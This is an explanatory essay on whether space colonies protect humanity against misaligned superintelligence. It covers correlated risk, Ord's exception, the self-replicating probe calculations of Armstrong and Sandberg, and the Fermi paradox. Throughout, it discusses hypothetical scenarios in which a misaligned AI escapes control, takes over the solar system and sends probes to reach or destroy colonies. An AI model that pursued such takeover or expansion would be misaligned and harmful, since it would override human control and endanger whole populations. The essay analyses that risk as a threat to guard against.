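# Misaligned superintelligence spreading through space, and whether colonies are a hedge against it

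## The hedge argument and the AI exception

Space settlement means founding permanent human communities away from Earth, on the Moon or Mars, in artificial habitats, or one day around other stars. One common argument for it is that it would make human extinction less likely, because people living elsewhere could survive a disaster that killed everyone on Earth. On this view, a colony is a hedge, meaning something that keeps its value if the main plan fails.

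Discussions of space colonies as a hedge usually focus on asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war. Artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control is a newer concern, and it is much less clear that a colony would help against it. Some people who generally favor space settlement doubt that it would.

### The insurance argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott has argued for many years that space colonies are a hedge against extinction. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) described them as "a life insurance policy" against catastrophes on Earth, including ones that nobody expects. He estimated that even one colony might as much as double humanity's long-term prospects. In an interview for DW's *A tale of two camps and possibly two planets* (2017), he added that life has always fought extinction by making copies and storing them elsewhere. Elon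 Musk gives a similar reason for his planned Martian city. According to Noema's *The Mars Delusion*, he expects the city within 30 years, with "civilization secured".

For a careful statement of the argument it is better to go to a philosopher. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, speaks of "pockets" of humanity, and counts two pockets as catastrophe independent if a catastrophe in one does not necessarily cause a catastrophe in the other. Lightly paraphrased, the argument then runs:

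1. An event ends civilisation, or the species, only if it hits every pocket of humanity.
2. Making the pockets catastrophe independent makes it far less likely that an event hits all of them.
3. Settling space would make the pockets catastrophe independent.
4. So settling space makes it far less likely that an event hits all of them.

People find this attractive because each extra world makes extinction much less likely, if the fate of one world has no bearing on the fate of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each world independently has a 10% chance of dying in the coming century. Humanity's chance of dying out is then 10% with one world, 1% (0.1 × 0.1) with two, and 0.1% with three. In general, if each of *n* worlds fails independently with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability *p*ⁿ.

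That figure covers a single century, and what happens afterwards depends on whether survivors can rebuild. If nobody ever resettles a dead world, the last of the three worlds survives only about 18 centuries on average, compared with 10 for a lone planet. But if survivors resettle every dead world before the next century begins, the risk of extinction stays at 0.001 per century, and humanity can expect to last about 1,000 centuries. Most of the value of the insurance therefore comes from survivors' ability to help or resettle a stricken world. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, an essay on an Oxford ethics blog, makes the related point that after a disaster on one world, people elsewhere could still send relief.

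### What happens without independence

The calculation holds only if the worlds fail independently. Engineers know this problem well, because they often install two or three copies of a part so that the system survives when one breaks. The reliability engineer Rausand explains in *Common Cause Failures* that the chance of two items both failing is the chance that the second fails, multiplied by the chance that the first fails *given that the second has failed*. That last factor equals the first item's ordinary chance of failing only if the items are independent. If the failure of one world guarantees the failure of the other, the factor is 1 and the chance of losing both is 1 × 0.1, or 0.1, so the second planet does not reduce the risk.

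Most real dangers lie somewhere between these extremes. In the example below, each world's total risk stays at 0.1, but part of it comes from a cause that strikes every world together, and the rest is independent. The chances of losing everything show how quickly the benefit shrinks as the shared part grows.

| Part of each world's 0.1 risk that strikes all worlds together | One world | Three worlds | Ten worlds |
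|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.001 | one in ten billion |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| All of it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The chance of losing every world can't fall below the risk they share. With a shared risk of just 0.01, the chance of losing all three worlds is about ten times what the simple calculation gives, and adding seven more worlds barely reduces it.

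The same pattern turns up in spaceflight hardware. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a study by Stott, Britton and colleagues at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, considers a system of three identical parts that fails when any two of them fail. The chance of failure is roughly 3Q₁² + 3Q₂ + Q₃, where Q₁ is the chance that a given part fails by itself, Q₂ the chance that a shared cause takes out a given pair, and Q₃ the chance that a shared cause takes out all three. Only Q₁ is squared, so when these chances are small, independent failures add much less to the total than shared failures of similar probability. If Q₁ is 0.01, independent failures contribute 0.0003, which is less than the contribution from a shared cause with a one in a thousand chance of occurring.

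### Superintelligence and misalignment

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science, engineering and strategy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a weaker term that roughly means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work about as well as people can. Forecasts made in 2026 for AI at or near these levels range from the next few years to mid-century and beyond.

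An AI is misaligned (Ord and Gottlieb write "unaligned") if it pursues goals that conflict with what humans need or value, or that leave no room for those things. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of him, retells it. Someone gives a powerful AI the task of improving the output of a paperclip factory. If the AI can improve itself to pursue that goal, it eventually turns first the whole Earth, and then "increasing portions of space", into paperclip factories. The people in its way die because the AI has another use for the matter and energy they depend on, and it need not hate them for this to happen.

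Bostrom's example already reaches beyond Earth, and the usual proposal for how an AI would get there is the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann. Nobody has built one. Unlike a colony ship, it would not have to carry people and keep them alive, and the sender would have to launch only the first few. If every probe made two new ones at each stop, 37 rounds of copying would turn one probe into more than 100 billion, about the lowest common estimate for the number of stars in the Milky Way.

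### Ord's exception

The best-known statement of the AI exception is in *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord on the risks to humanity's long-term future. Ord accepts the statistical argument, at least for a growing number of settled places whose fates are independent. But he points out that many risks are correlated. If one settlement suffers disease, war, tyranny or the permanent locking-in of bad values, the others become somewhat more likely to suffer it too. The most extreme cases he gives are unaligned AGI and vacuum collapse, which he calls "almost completely correlated: if they affect one planet, they will likely affect all."

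Ord concludes that settling space helps, because it removes the uncorrelated risks, but that it is "by no means sufficient" for safety. Humanity would still have to deal with the remaining dangers directly. He writes that the statistical argument applies only to independent risks, which is slightly too strict, because colonies also give partial protection against partly shared risks, as the table shows. But if the AI risk is shared almost completely, colonies would still offer little protection against it.

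Gottlieb agrees that unaligned AGI is a plausible exception, but replies that this shows only that colonies cannot remove every existential risk, and "No one thought that anyway." He is right, but it matters how much of the risk the exception covers. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, and the chance from all causes at one in six. Colonies protect best against natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which on these figures make up less than a thousandth of the total risk. Ord attributes much of the rest to engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. If his estimates are right, colonies protect mainly against the smaller risks.

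Some have instead treated AI as a reason to leave Earth. *The goodness of being multi-planetary* quotes a passage from *The Economist* in which the physicist Stephen Hawking names malevolent AI among the dangers to which a one-planet species is highly vulnerable. The essay itself takes a middle position. It counts malevolent AI as a joint risk, one that would probably threaten more than one world, but argues that dispersion still improves the odds of survival and gives people time to respond.

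Ord states the correlation in a single sentence and offers no mechanism, so his passage does not settle who is right. The comparison with vacuum collapse does not help much either. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a state of lower energy and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying ordinary matter. Physics alone would carry it to every colony within reach, whereas a misaligned AI on Earth would need both a way to reach a colony and a reason to do so. It might easily have both, but that requires an argument, and the answer could differ between a base on the Moon and a ship halfway to another star.

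Worlds could also fail together without anything travelling between them. Rausand distinguishes a cascade, where one failure causes the next, from a common-cause failure, where several items fail from the same cause because they share a weakness. He advises looking for shared weaknesses by looking for similarities, including the same location, environment, design and software. A Martian colony differs from Earth in location and environment, but its software may be the same. Colonists who bring Earth's knowledge of computing could build the same kind of AI and lose control of it in the same way, even if Earth's AI never targeted them.

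### Surviving without a future

So far, "failure" has meant the death of a world, but a colony might survive and still lose nearly everything. Gottlieb follows Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers is another. Gottlieb also describes a future in which art, science and learning have vanished and later generations do not know what they have lost, which would count as a catastrophe even if nobody were in pain.

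If a superintelligence took Earth and the rest of the solar system but left one Martian town alone, with its ice and sunlight, and never let anybody leave, the townspeople might live well for a very long time, and their lives would matter. By the standard of Gottlieb's numbered argument, the colony would even have succeeded as a hedge, because the argument's conclusion concerns only extinction and the collapse of civilisation. Yet humanity would have permanently lost almost all of what it could have become, which is an existential catastrophe on the usual definition. The town also could not resettle the dead worlds, and it was the prospect of resettlement that made the arithmetic so favourable.

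How much this matters depends on how good the surviving future would be. Forethought's *Better Futures* treats surviving and flourishing as separate goals. In one of its examples, eliminating extinction risk raises humanity's chance of having a future by 20 percentage points, but that future is only 10% as good as it could be. The gain is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best attainable future. The future of a single town under permanent confinement would presumably be worth much less than 10% of the best. To be a full hedge against AI, a colony therefore has to keep its people alive and keep their future open.

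### Four questions about any colony

All of this depends on a colony that can support itself without Earth, which is a large assumption. Gott thought that eight settlers and about 500 tons of equipment could start a self-supporting colony on Mars, but he estimated that it would have only 8,000 people after 300 years. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a Martian colony would need at least a century before it could feed a million people. If the faster AI forecasts are right, superintelligence will arrive before a self-supporting colony does. A settlement that starves when the supply ships stop is no hedge, so what follows assumes that the colony is self-supporting. Whether it would then share Earth's fate depends on the answers to four questions.

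1. Can the AI enter by signal? Radio and laser links carry software and messages at the speed of light, far faster than any ship. They also need somebody at the other end who listens, and who runs or believes what arrives.
2. Can the AI arrive physically? A probe needs no invitation, but it has to cross the distance. *The goodness of being multi-planetary* counts remoteness among the natural advantages of Mars, because any weapon would have to be interplanetary. That is a real obstacle for a human army, and perhaps a small one for a machine that can wait and can build what it needs on the way.
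3. Would the AI attack? An AI with no interest in a colony might ignore it. It might also want the colony's raw materials, or fear what the colonists could do later.
4. Might the colony build a misaligned AI of its own? Distance gives no protection here. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose view Gottlieb discusses, fears that spreading into space would loosen the restraints on dangerous technologies, superintelligence included. Gottlieb doubts it, on the ground that colonists should know that living off Earth does not make them safe from such a machine. But knowing of a danger is one thing and avoiding it is another, and people on Earth who know about this one are building more capable AI anyway.

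## How fast a superintelligence could spread: the Armstrong and Sandberg design

Whether an AI could physically reach a colony depends on what it could send, how fast that would travel, and what the launch would cost. Mars is far easier to reach than another star. Ordinary rockets already get to Mars in months, while a present-day spacecraft would need tens of thousands of years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun.

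*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) is the best-known attempt to work out how much better an advanced civilisation could do. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, investigated whether one civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They were interested in why nobody has seen any aliens, which is harder to explain if travel between galaxies is easy, and were not writing about hostile AI. But their probes carry an AI instead of a crew and build what they need on arrival, so the design suits a superintelligence at least as well as people.

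### Reasoning about machines that nobody has built

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering. It means working out what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly build, even if no one can build it today. They say it is much easier to show that a device breaks no physical law than to show when, how or whether anyone could build it.

Armstrong and Sandberg's design rests on two assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to do deliberately anything that happens in nature. Bacteria copy themselves and brains think, so people should eventually be able to build self-replicating machines and AI. The second is that any task people can do can be automated. The size of a task then matters much less, because machines that build more machines can take on jobs as large as dismantling a planet.

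These assumptions give little indication of when the spread could begin. Armstrong and Sandberg think self-replicators and AI will plausibly be available "over the next few millennia". A superintelligence might develop the technology much sooner if it did research far faster than people do, but that is a further assumption, and testing mines, furnaces and engines would take time however fast it could think.

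### A replicator weighing 30 grams

The design distinguishes the replicator, which copies itself at the destination, from the probe, which is the replicator plus its rocket and everything else launched with it. The replicator's mass matters more than any other number in the paper because the probe's mass is proportional to it.

Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as the upper limit for the mass of a self-replicating probe. The figure comes from *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980), which described a fusion-powered craft using technology not very far beyond that of its time. For a lower limit they cite a paper design for a molecular assembler with a mass of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, though they admit there is no engineering path to building it. Living things that copy themselves fall between these limits. An *E. coli* bacterium weighs 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kg. The smallest acorns weigh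 a gram, and an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. A gram of DNA can hold about 9 × 10²⁰ bits, so a few grams would be enough to store the AI and its blueprints. They settle on 30 grams, including the AI and its manipulator arms.

The acorn is weaker support than it looks, because it grows in soil, air and water at a comfortable temperature, while the replicator would have to start from bare rock on an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that this is harder, but say the replicator would have lasers, mass spectrometers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry. They also calculate the mass of the AI's stored data, but don't give a separate figure for its processors, power supply and cooling, which could be heavier than the data storage. According to *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016),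 the computing payload drives the design of an AI spacecraft.

A 30-gram seed would also need 24 doublings to reach 500 tonnes, which takes two years if the machinery doubles every month and 24 years if it doubles every year. Colonists in the same star system might notice the growth during that time.

### Stopping at the other end

A launcher at home can supply the speed, so the probe carries fuel only for braking. It has to brake somehow, or it will fly straight past its target. Armstrong and Sandberg use ordinary rocket braking, and for speeds close to that of light the rocket equation is

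Δv = c · tanh[(I/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the change in speed, m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ is the mass left afterwards (the 30-gram replicator), and I/c measures how much push the rocket gets from each kilogram it throws out, as a fraction of the speed of light. Turned round, the equation gives the mass needed at launch:

m₀/m₁ = exp[artanh(Δv/c) ÷ (I/c)]

I/c equals √(2η − η²), where η is the share of the fuel's mass that becomes energy. Fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, converts less than 0.4% of their mass. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 5% of the rocket's mass for the engine and other hardware, which the probe also gradually uses up as reaction mass. They get I/c values of 0.567 for antimatter, 0.0843 for fusion and 0.0397 for fission.

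For the fusion probe at 0.8c, the artanh of 0.8 is 1.099, and dividing by 0.0843 gives about 13. The exponential of that is roughly 450,000, so stopping 30 grams takes 13.6 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 15. A fission probe at the same speed would need 32 million tonnes, so they limit it to 0.5c, where it needs 35 tonnes. With antimatter, a 5 kg probe can stop from 0.99c.

Because the relation is exponential, a slightly less efficient engine would need far more fuel. If the fusion exhaust gave half as much push per kilogram, the ratio of 450,000 would be squared, and the 15-tonne probe would become one of about 6 million tonnes. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, Sandberg calls the rocket equation his least favourite in physics. He advises critics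 of the design to look for limits on engine efficiency and on how small the payload can be.

### Dust, Mercury and the launch

At these speeds a speck of dust hits like a bomb. Armstrong and Sandberg leave out shielding and suppose that the probe can survive the blast of a grenade, about 800,000 joules, and repair any lesser damage. At 0.99c a grain of 1.5 × 10⁻¹² kg, perhaps a hundredth of a millimetre across, is enough to destroy it. They deal with this by sending spares. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

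R = exp(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A the probe's frontal area and ρ the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. The product dAρ is the average number of fatal hits on the way. With a frontal area of 1 cm², the farthest galaxies come out at about 3.4 fatal hits, which makes R about 31, and they send 40. The slower probes need only two per galaxy.

Launching billions of probes takes a lot of energy. To supply it, Armstrong and Sandberg propose surrounding the Sun with a swarm of light-collecting mirrors made from the planet Mercury. Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. These power machinery that digs up the planet, launches the material into space and turns half of it into new collectors, which beam back power for more digging. They assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, that a tenth of this power lifts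 material, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place.

Disassembly goes quickly because the collectors made in each round power a much larger next round. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules. On the assumptions above, the first square kilometre of panels can lift enough material in five years to make roughly 670 square kilometres of collectors, and each new square kilometre can do the same. After about six rounds, Mercury is used up. The paper's own calculation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years.

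The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as coilguns (long rows of electromagnets that pull the probe along without touching it) or large lasers. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half the launcher's energy ends up in the probe. Faster probes can reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away and slower probes never catch up with them.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
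|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5c | 0.8c | 0.99c |
| Mass of one probe at launch | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Energy of motion of one probe | 4.9 × 10²⁰ J | 9.0 × 10²⁰ J | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ J |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Time for the swarm to power every launch | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| The same with a 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

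The six hours in the title refer to the fusion probes, which need the most energy of the three. A fourth version, a 1 kg probe with no braking rocket, is meant for galaxies so distant that cosmic expansion would do most of the braking. The preprint's table lists its kinetic energy as 5.47 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is ten times too high. The correct figure is 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, which matches the paper's totals. Launching ten billion of these probes, more than two for every reachable galaxy, would take about 14 seconds of the Sun's total output, not counting losses.

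### The cost of chasing one colony

An AI that wanted to destroy a single colony would not need to colonise the universe or take Mercury apart. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) puts humanity's present power use at 20 trillion watts, which comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁰ joules a year. One fusion probe at 0.8c carries 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Launching it would take as much energy as the world uses in about 17 months, or in nearly three years if the launcher wastes half.

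That much energy is far beyond any present space programme, but it is small compared with the Sun's output. If collectors worked as well as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, 19,000 square kilometres of them near Mercury's orbit could gather it in a year. That area is slightly smaller than Slovenia and about half a trillionth of the full swarm. On their assumptions about growth, mining on Mercury would provide that much collector area within ten years.

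A slower probe takes far less energy to launch, because each kilogram carries less energy and the probe needs much less fuel to stop. The table below applies the rocket equation to probes at four speeds, assuming the paper's fusion engine. It gives the energy each probe carries as the time the world now takes to use that much, excluding launcher losses.

| Speed | Launch mass with a 30 g replicator | World energy use for the 30 g replicator | World energy use for a 500-tonne replicator |
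|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.1 kg | 2 seconds | 1.2 years |
| 0.2c | 0.3 kg | 31 seconds | 16 years |
| 0.5c | 20 kg | 4 hours | 7,400 years |
| 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 1.4 years | 24 million years |

A chase at 0.8c takes little energy only with the 30-gram replicator. If the same probe had to deliver 500 tonnes, it would carry about 1.5 × 10²⁸ joules, and the AI would need something like the swarm around the Sun. At 0.1c the size of the replicator matters much less, because even the 500-tonne version takes about as much energy as the 30-gram version does at 0.8c.

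The smallest figures in the table are unrealistically low. If hardware makes up 5% of the rocket, the engine of the 0.1c probe weighs about three grams, and nobody has built a fusion engine of any size. In practice, the energy needed would depend on the weight of the lightest workable engine. But even a ten-tonne probe at 0.1c, over 100,000 times heavier than the one in the table, would carry only as much energy as the world uses in 63 hours.

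With antimatter fuel, a probe at 0.99c would take much less energy, equal to under two days of world energy use. That figure includes the energy stored in the fuel but not the losses in making it. The probe would need a couple of kilograms of antimatter, and physicists have so far made much less than a millionth of a gram.

Besides energy, a launch needs a launcher, and a coilgun has to be long enough for the probe to reach full speed inside it. Even if the probe could withstand an acceleration of a million times Earth's gravity, the barrel for 0.8c would be about 6 million kilometres long, or about 16 times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. The length is proportional to the energy per kilogram, so for 0.1c it would be about 46,000 kilometres. Armstrong and Sandberg mention lasers and particle beams as ways to avoid the barrel, and Sandberg says in the MIRI interview that lasers might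 turn out best. The launcher might still be enormous, even though supplying the energy for one probe doesn't require construction on the scale of the solar system.

An attacker could avoid most of these requirements with a probe meant only to ram its target, which needs no braking fuel and no replicator because it does not have to stop. One kilogram at 0.8c carries 6 × 10¹⁶ joules, comparable to a 14-megatonne nuclear weapon, and the world uses that much energy in 50 minutes. Hitting a target from light-years away is hard if it is a moving ship and easier if it is a planet, but a planet can absorb many such hits. To take over a star system, or to make sure that nobody there survives, the AI would probably need machines that stop and build.

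### Slower probes

Other designs are much slower, mainly because they assume less. Freitas based his probe, REPRO, on Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society study of an uncrewed fusion craft that would fly past Barnard's Star, about six light-years away. REPRO carries fuel for both launch and braking, so it weighs 10.7 million tonnes when it leaves. It burns fuel for four years to reach 0.12c, coasts for 43 years, and brakes for about four.

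REPRO then puts a 443-tonne package on a moon of a giant planet. The package builds a factory over 500 years, and the factory then makes one new REPRO every 500 years. Much of the delay comes from collecting 10 million tonnes of deuterium and helium-3 from the giant planet's atmosphere. Freitas describes the design as a demonstration that such a probe is plausible, not as a blueprint.

Later work assumes speeds in the same range or lower. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) assumes 0.01c, with 1,000 years between a probe's arrival and the departure of its offspring, and notes that others have used 0.1c. At the slow extreme, *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) assumes present rockets, which need 40,000 years to reach the nearest star. Even these rockets would put a probe in every star system of the Galaxy within 100 million years. According to *The Cosmological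 Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), several authors have argued that such probes could fill the Galaxy in far less time than it has existed, which raises the question of why we see none.

These studies are about how long it takes to fill a galaxy, but a colony's more immediate concern is when the first probe arrives. That depends mainly on travel time. Copying time hardly matters unless the probe has to build a large industry before it can do harm. If the probe needed 500 years to set up a factory on a nearby moon, the colony would have a long time to find it.

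Osmanov (2026), in *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes*, proposes using a pulsar, a fast-spinning neutron star with a very strong magnetic field, as the launcher. An electrically charged probe would slide outwards along the rotating field like a bead on a spinning wire. The fastest-spinning pulsars could accelerate a speck 20 nanometres across to over 0.999c, and ordinary ones to at least 0.04c. His earlier studies had assumed 0.01c.

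This does not help much with a pursuit from Earth, because the nearest known pulsars are hundreds of light-years away and the AI would first have to travel farther than most colonies it might want to chase. Osmanov does not discuss how the probes would brake, and expects that such small probes could do only simple tasks.

Extra speed gains little at the top of the range in any case. *Relativistic Colonization*, a forum post written in response to the design, suggests probes that gather material and copy themselves in flight to keep speeding up. A commenter replied that going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes an extraordinary amount of energy and saves very little time. The same is true at lower speeds when the target is close. A trip to a star 4.2 light-years away takes 42 years at 0.1c, 8.4 years at 0.5c and 5.3 years at 0.8c. Going from 0.5c to 0.8c saves about three years and multiplies the energy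 needed for the 30-gram fusion probe by more than 3,000.

### Pursuit between nearby stars

Armstrong and Sandberg regard dust and rocket efficiency as the two weakest parts of their design, which is for flights between galaxies, where space contains very little matter. They note that there is much more matter inside a galaxy, possibly so much that launching from the Sun would be unfeasible, and suggest starting from staging points outside the Galaxy. A pursuer heading for a colony at a nearby star can't avoid the matter this way, because the whole trip is inside the Galaxy.

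In the MIRI interview, Sandberg says that dust can be a few million times denser inside galaxies than between them, which would cut the distance an unshielded probe can expect to travel from more than a billion parsecs to about a thousand. That is about 3,300 light-years, far enough to reach any nearby star, so on this estimate dust does not rule out travel even at 0.99c.

*Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) uses a dust density near the Sun of 6.2 × 10⁻²⁴ kg per cubic metre, about 600 million times the 10⁻³² that Armstrong and Sandberg use for the space between galaxies. The comparison is inexact, because the second figure leaves out grains smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. If dangerous grains are more common near the Sun in the same proportion, an unshielded probe with a frontal area of 1 cm² travelling at 0.99c would go only about six light-years,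 on average, before a fatal hit. An AI would then need about 27 probes to get one through to a star 20 light-years away, and more than ten million for a star at 100 light-years.

The estimates run from six light-years to several thousand, and nobody can narrow them down yet because grains heavy enough to be fatal are too rare and too hard to observe. *Project Icarus* (2010) reports that spacecraft in the solar system have detected interstellar grains of at least 10⁻¹³ kg. But the smallest fatal grain at 0.99c is about 15 times heavier.

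The frontal area of 1 cm² is also hard to believe for the heavier probes. If the 5 kg antimatter probe were as dense as water, it would have to be a needle 50 metres long. At the same density, the 15-tonne fusion probe would be 150 kilometres long and would start to take hits from the side, a problem Sandberg raises. A wider probe meets dust in proportion to its frontal area, and the number of spares needed grows exponentially with that area. The AI would therefore have to shield heavy probes, because sending more of them would not solve the problem.

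At low speeds, shielding looks manageable. For a flight of six light-years, *Project Icarus* estimates that dust would wear away about 5 kg of shielding per square metre at 0.1c and 20 kg, or 7 to 8 mm of quartz, at 0.2c. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, studied a gram-scale craft meant to reach Alpha Centauri at 0.2c and found that dust could remove about half a millimetre of its surface. *Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles* (2023) recommends 1.4 to 3 mm of shielding for a similar craft, and more once charged particles are included. These figures differ by a factor of about ten, but needing a few millimetres of shielding would not stop an AI intent on spreading.

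In 2010 Schneider and colleagues called dust the principal obstacle to fast interstellar flight. *A Comment on "The Far Future of Exoplanet Direct Characterization"* (2010) replied that they had exaggerated the problem by assuming a speed of 0.3c, faster than even a very ambitious probe was likely to go. This is a good argument for slow probes, but it doesn't apply to a design that calls for 0.8c.

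*Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) notes that no theory describes what happens when a dust grain hits a solid near the speed of light. Each atom in the grain carries far more energy than the bonds that hold it in place, so the grain behaves more like a drop of plasma. Interstellar gas is also a danger, because at these speeds it becomes a beam of penetrating radiation. According to *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (2017), stopping it at 0.995c takes at least 10 metres of titanium. A shield that thick with a front of just 1 cm² would weigh 4.5 kg, nearly as much as the whole antimatter probe. Sandberg mentions an informal analysis suggesting that atom-by-atom construction could provide good enough shielding for interstellar travel, but it is unpublished, so other people can't check it.

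Shielding also makes braking harder. For a fusion probe, each kilogram still attached when it stops adds about 3 kg to the launch mass at 0.1c, 680 kg at 0.5c and 450 tonnes at 0.8c. The probe could drop its shield before braking, but it would then have no protection from the dust around its destination.

A magnetic sail might replace the rocket. It is a superconducting loop whose magnetic field pushes against charged particles in space, slowing the craft without fuel. Sandberg cites a calculation by Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin in which such a sail slows a probe from 0.99c to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. He adds that a braking distance of a few hundred light-years hardly matters on a trip between galaxies. But a probe sent to a star 20 light-years away would pass it long before stopping. A sail could still do some of the braking at lower speeds.

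For a probe that has to stop at a nearby star, 0.1c to 0.2c is a defensible range. Published shielding estimates cover these speeds, the energy needed is manageable even with a heavy engine, and a 500-tonne replicator would work at 0.1c. Half the speed of light is a reasonable guess for a mature technology, if the replicator is small and the shield holds, and I think assuming a lower speed would understate the danger. Reaching 0.8c, however, would require a replicator of a few grams or tens of grams, a nearly ideal fusion engine and untested shielding, and 0.99c would require kilograms of antimatter as well.

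These speeds are for reaching a colony that stays where it is. Catching a ship already under way also depends on the ship's speed and head start.

### Replicating machines today

Every version of the chase that ends in a takeover depends on a self-replicating machine, which nobody has built. The theory is sound. In the middle of the twentieth century, von Neumann showed how a machine could reproduce by using one set of instructions twice. It follows the instructions to build a new machine, then copies them and gives the new machine the copy. Freitas describes von Neumann's simplest example, a pattern on a grid of squares with a body of 80 by 400 cells and a tail of instructions 150,000 cells long. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that a version of von Neumann's replicator now runs in Golly, a program for simulating such grids.

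On a grid, every part is available and nothing wears out. Early physical replicators similarly relied on favorable surroundings. By 1980 several inventors had built simple devices that copied themselves, but only when supplied with ready-made parts. That year a NASA summer study took on the harder problem of starting from rock. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the study's concept for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas also made the first quantitative engineering analysis of a self-replicating interstellar probe, and the physicist Frank Tipler later popularized the idea.

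Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, wrote that self-replicating probes "remain hypothetical to date", and that existing replicating robots still relied on prefabricated parts. They proposed a probe of less than 100 kg, based on current and near-term technology, that could reproduce about 70% of its own mass, mostly by 3D printing. It would bring its microchips and other microelectronics from Earth.

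If every copy needs 30% of its mass from home, a given cargo of parts makes only about three times as many probes as it would without any copying, and then the process stops. That is useful for exploring asteroids, but the interstellar designs depend on endless doubling.

Ellery is more hopeful and thinks full self-replication is achievable in the near term. He prefers large machines to microscopic ones because they are closer to what engineers can already build. He may well be right, but large machines would make a fast pursuit harder because they need so much energy to travel above 0.2c.

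Borgue and Hein also said the main limit on self-replicating probes was the weakness of AI, since no system in 2020 could have run mines and factories by itself. AI has improved greatly since then, and a superintelligence would by definition remove that limit. It would still need equipment that turns rock into pure metals, engines and processors. The smallest existing system that makes advanced microchips from raw materials is a supply chain spread over several continents, and nobody knows how far a superintelligence could shrink it.

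## What the empty sky says about expanding AIs

If machines can travel between stars at a tenth of the speed of light or more, a superintelligence that aliens built long ago could have reached us by now. The Galaxy is about ten billion years old, and many of its stars are older than the Sun. Yet astronomers have found no alien probes in the solar system and no sign of large-scale engineering anywhere else. This is the Fermi paradox. Some people take it as evidence that superintelligences do not expand. If they are right, a distant colony would be safer.

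### Hart, Tipler and the missing probes

The argument goes back to papers by Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980. *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) recounts Hart's calculation that a civilisation whose probes travelled at 0.1c could spread through the whole Galaxy in as little as 650,000 years. He allowed for a pause at each new star, and his upper limit was 2 million years, one five-thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Tipler's paper, "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist", based the argument on self-replicating probes.

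The argument has two steps. First, if anyone in the Galaxy had launched such probes more than a few million years ago, the probes would be here by now, and they are not, so nobody did. Second, advanced civilisations would eventually launch them, so there have been no such civilisations. The second step looks weak for any single civilisation, which might have many reasons to stay at home, but it gets stronger as the number of civilisations grows. If a thousand civilisations each independently had a 1% chance of launching probes, the chance that none did would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

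In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the astronomer David Kipping reviews the main replies. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested in 1983 that aliens might have bypassed the solar system because intelligence was evolving here, or that some civilisations had built machines to prey on the probes. Kipping answers that the first idea needs one policy to hold across the whole Galaxy. Against the second, he cites a 2019 study by Forgan, which found that predators would not generally reduce the number of probes much. Others have suggested that colonisation spreads unevenly and that we live in one of the large gaps it leaves. This explanation works better for living settlers, who need particular kinds of planets, than for machines that can use almost any rock.

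### Why AI does not explain the silence

The economist Robin Hanson introduced the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it so unlikely that lifeless matter will produce a civilisation that spreads through space. If the filter is behind us, perhaps because life hardly ever begins, humanity has already got through it. If it is ahead, something usually stops civilisations at about our stage, and AI is an obvious candidate.

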